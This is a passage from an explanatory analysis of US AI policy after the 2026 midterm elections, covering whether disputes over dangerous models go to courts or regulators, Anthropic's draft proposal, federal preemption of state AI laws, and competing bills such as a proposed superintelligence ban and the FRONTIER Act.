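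This explanation could become too convenient, since one can always find a difference between two forums after the event. But if it is right, developers will want disputes about dangerous models to go before judges who demand proof, and safety advocates will want rules that apply until a company shows that its model is safe. Anthropic's draft fits the first prediction, and the criticism of it fits the second. If a developer voluntarily accepted a presumption that its own models were unsafe, that would count against the explanation.

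### After the midterms

The new Congress changes the bargaining more than it changes the evidence. In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) expects the Democratic victory to upend Republican plans to override state AI laws. Before the election, some Democrats had feared that Republicans would push through a bill before the new members took their seats, perhaps one that John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in the Senate. According to Newsroom America, Hashim predicted that a law on frontier models would pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might even sign it.

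Newton was more cautious. He recalled that Congress had argued about social media for years after 2016 without passing meaningful regulation, which left the matter largely to judges and juries. If that happened with AI, courts would again make the most important decisions, and uncertainty there tends to favour the companies, unless lawsuits uncovered documents as damaging as the tobacco industry's.

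Democrats also disagree about what to do with their majority, and Irwin and colleagues think they are likely to split because many different kinds of Democrat won. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them, has proposed a ban on superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for developers who defy it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) lists his bill among the responses to the summer's incidents. Trahan's FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let development continue under outside assessment. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to survive the election, but thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.
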